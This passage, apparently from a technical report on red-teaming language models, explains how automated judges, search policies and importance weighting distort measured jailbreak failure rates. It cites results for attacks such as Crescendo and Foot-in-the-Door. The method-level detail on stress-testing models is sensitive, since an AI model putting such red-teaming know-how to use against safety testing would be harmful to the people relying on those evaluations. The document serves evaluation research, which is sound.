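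The failure rate depended heavily on the choice of writer and judge. The researchers tested Kimi K2.6 with all 49 combinations of seven writers and seven judges. When GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts, the failure rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that gap may reflect different prompts, because each judge's scores guided its own search. On unchanged benchmark prompts, the failure rate was between 0% and 5.5% with every judge. But nearly all of those responses were harmless, so we can't learn much from this check about how the judges treat the harder cases that a search produces.

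In another check, six models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi was the writer, the tested model and the judge, and agreed with 98.9% of them. The review didn't cover the runs that ended at 27.7% and 77.0%. Zhang, Lv and colleagues also caution that the reviewers were all language models, which may share the same errors, and recommend human labels for any absolute claim about safety.

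### What judge errors do to a search

Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful responses and 198 harmless ones, so only 31% (90/288) of the flagged responses are harmful.

In a search, as in a bandit, false flags also affect where the tester looks next. Suppose 150 of the 198 false flags come from a group of 300 prompts that ask for crime fiction, where the responses are all harmless but the judge wrongly flags half of them as real instructions. Another group of 200 prompts produces 40 harmful responses, and the judge flags about 18% of that group. A greedy search that has learned both flag rates will choose the fiction group. With 300 queries, it collects 150 flags, all of them false. Its flag rate is 50%, compared with 2.9% for the whole pool, so the tester would report a lift of 17.

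The tester can limit the damage by sending each flagged response to a second judge before updating the surrogate with the label. If the second judge overturns a flag, the surrogate lowers its estimates for similar prompts instead of raising them, and the search moves elsewhere. Across all 288 flags, a second judge with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm 81 harmful responses and about four harmless ones, so 95% of the confirmed responses would be harmful. If the second judge instead repeated half of the first judge's false flags, that share would fall to 45%.

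Shared errors seem to be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels of responses to attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. For several kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. The test was hard because people labelled only responses that a separate automated judge had flagged as harmful. Testers also send flagged responses for rechecking, so a person should check at least a sample of them.

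Judge errors can also change how methods or models rank. One attack in the same study samples many responses and keeps the one most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful. A tester has to estimate that share separately for each method, because a method that generates many candidates or optimises the judge's score gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

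*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 24% of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Requiring several judges to agree can also change how the methods rank. In the MT-JailBench experiments, Zhang, Wei and colleagues counted a success only if three judges confirmed it. On GPT-4o, this cut Crescendo's success rate from 74.2% to 64.8% and that of another attack, Foot-in-the-Door, from 86.8% to 17.6%. Requiring unanimity may also discard some real successes, so the lower rates aren't necessarily correct.

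### Why a search's failure rate is not the rate in use

Even with a perfect judge, a search's failure rate doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, because the policy sends more prompts to areas where failures are common. In one CART run of 99 rounds, 58 of the 87 prompts after the opening survey went to two risk categories.

A longer search doesn't remove this bias. In the runs where GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts, the average cumulative failure rate rose only from 57.73% to 57.83% between 225 and 285 prompts. A rate this stable can still apply only to the prompts that the policy tends to select.

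Weights like those in Davidov and colleagues' calibration can correct for the policy's choices within the pool. The method is *inverse-probability weighting*, which *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. If the tester had a probability πᵢ of choosing prompt *i*, its result counts 1/πᵢ times:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) · the sum of *yᵢ*/πᵢ over the chosen prompts,

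where *yᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a surrogate divides 1,000 prompts into 100 that look risky and 900 that look safe. The tester queries a random 50 of the risky ones, a probability of 0.5, and a random 45 of the others, a probability of 0.05. Ten of the risky prompts fail, and so does one of the others. The raw failure rate is 11/95, or 11.6%. With weights, the ten failures count twice each and the other one counts 20 times, which makes 40 failures in 1,000 prompts, or 4%.

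If those estimates are correct, the tester can compare this allocation with other ways of using 95 queries. Neyman allocation, a classical rule for estimating averages, gives each group queries in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results.

| Allocation of 95 queries | Expected failures found | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the whole pool | 3.8 | 1.9 percentage points |
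| 50 risky, 45 safe-looking | 11 | 2.0 percentage points |
| 22 risky, 73 safe-looking (Neyman) | 6.0 | 1.7 percentage points |

The search allocation finds nearly three times as many failures as random sampling and estimates the failure rate almost as precisely. The most precise estimate requires moving most of the queries to the group with few failures, so no single allocation is best for both finding failures and estimating their rate.

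Weighting requires every prompt to have a known, non-zero probability of selection. A greedy policy always picks the top-ranked prompt, so every other prompt has zero probability and no weight can account for it. The tester can instead draw prompts at random, with higher probabilities for those that look risky, and mix in some uniform draws. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use a similar mixture for engineering simulations so that the search eventually reaches isolated regions of failure.

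Uniform draws also limit the weights. If a fifth of the draws are uniform, every prompt has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no result counts more than five times as much as it would in a uniform sample. Without such a limit, the weighted estimate can become useless. In one experiment in *Generative Active Testing* (2026), some selection probabilities were so small that the weighted average had a higher error than the plain average, even though the plain average was biased.

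### Active testing

*Active testing* combines these weights with a surrogate that chooses which items to label. The aim is to estimate a model's average performance from few labels. Jannik Kossen and co-workers introduced it in *Active Testing* (2021), using weights from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). At each step, the program draws an item with a probability proportional to the loss that the surrogate expects, where the loss measures how wrong the tested model is. If the tester plans *n* labels from a pool of *N* items, and the program draws the *j*th item with probability *q*, the weight of that item's loss is

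1 + [(*N* − *n*)/(*N* − *j*)] · [1/((*N* − *j* + 1)*q*) − 1].

Under uniform choice, *q* is 1/(*N* − *j* + 1) and every weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first item drawn gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under uniform choice, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely.

Updating a surrogate after each label takes too much computation for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoid this by putting a few randomly chosen labelled examples in a language model's prompt and using that model as a fixed surrogate. The surrogate can be smaller than the tested model. For example, they used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose test items for the 70-billion-parameter version.

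Their method typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random choice, with a median reduction of 32% in their main experiment. They measure squared error, which halves when a random sample doubles in size, so a 32% reduction is equivalent to having about 47% more random labels. This gain is useful but far below the lifts from searches. The tasks were text classification, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, where errors are much more common than harmful responses are in most safety tests. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds easily obtained model predictions to the weighted estimate and reports narrower confidence intervals with fewer labels.

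Wrong labels caused the clearest failure. On one sentiment dataset, active testing with the 70-billion-parameter surrogate did badly until Berrada and colleagues removed 136 items with a very high loss, two-thirds of which had incorrect labels. The surrogate had probably predicted that the tested model would get these items right, which would have given them low sampling probabilities and therefore large weights. False flags from a safety judge could distort an estimate in the same way. In the example with 1,000 prompts, one false flag in the safe-looking group would add 20 failures to the estimate, or two percentage points.

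A tester normally runs active testing only once, so Berrada and colleagues also estimate its error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. Resampling wouldn't work for a search that has found no failures, because every resample would also contain none and the estimated error would be zero.

### Keeping a random sample beside the search

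Weights can't correct for a pool that differs from ordinary use. If the pool consists of attack prompts, even perfect weights only give the failure rate for those prompts. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the tester needs a random sample of real requests, run with the product's system prompt and settings.

A small random sample from the pool is also useful because it provides the prevalence, which the tester needs to calculate lift or recall. If a person labels the whole sample, including the responses that the judge passed, it also shows roughly how often the judge misses harm. The sample also includes prompts that the surrogate would never have chosen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the risk isn't necessarily low when red teams find none, and this is even more true of a search that has ignored most of its pool.

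A random sample can't measure the rate of very rare failures, because it will usually contain none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a specialised method to estimate failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of the paper's targets.

The tester should label the random sample before the search starts, so that the surrogate can train on the same queries that measure the baseline. After the search, the tester can check it by trying a few more random prompts. If one of them elicits harmful behaviour and the surrogate had ranked it near the bottom, the search has probably missed others like it.
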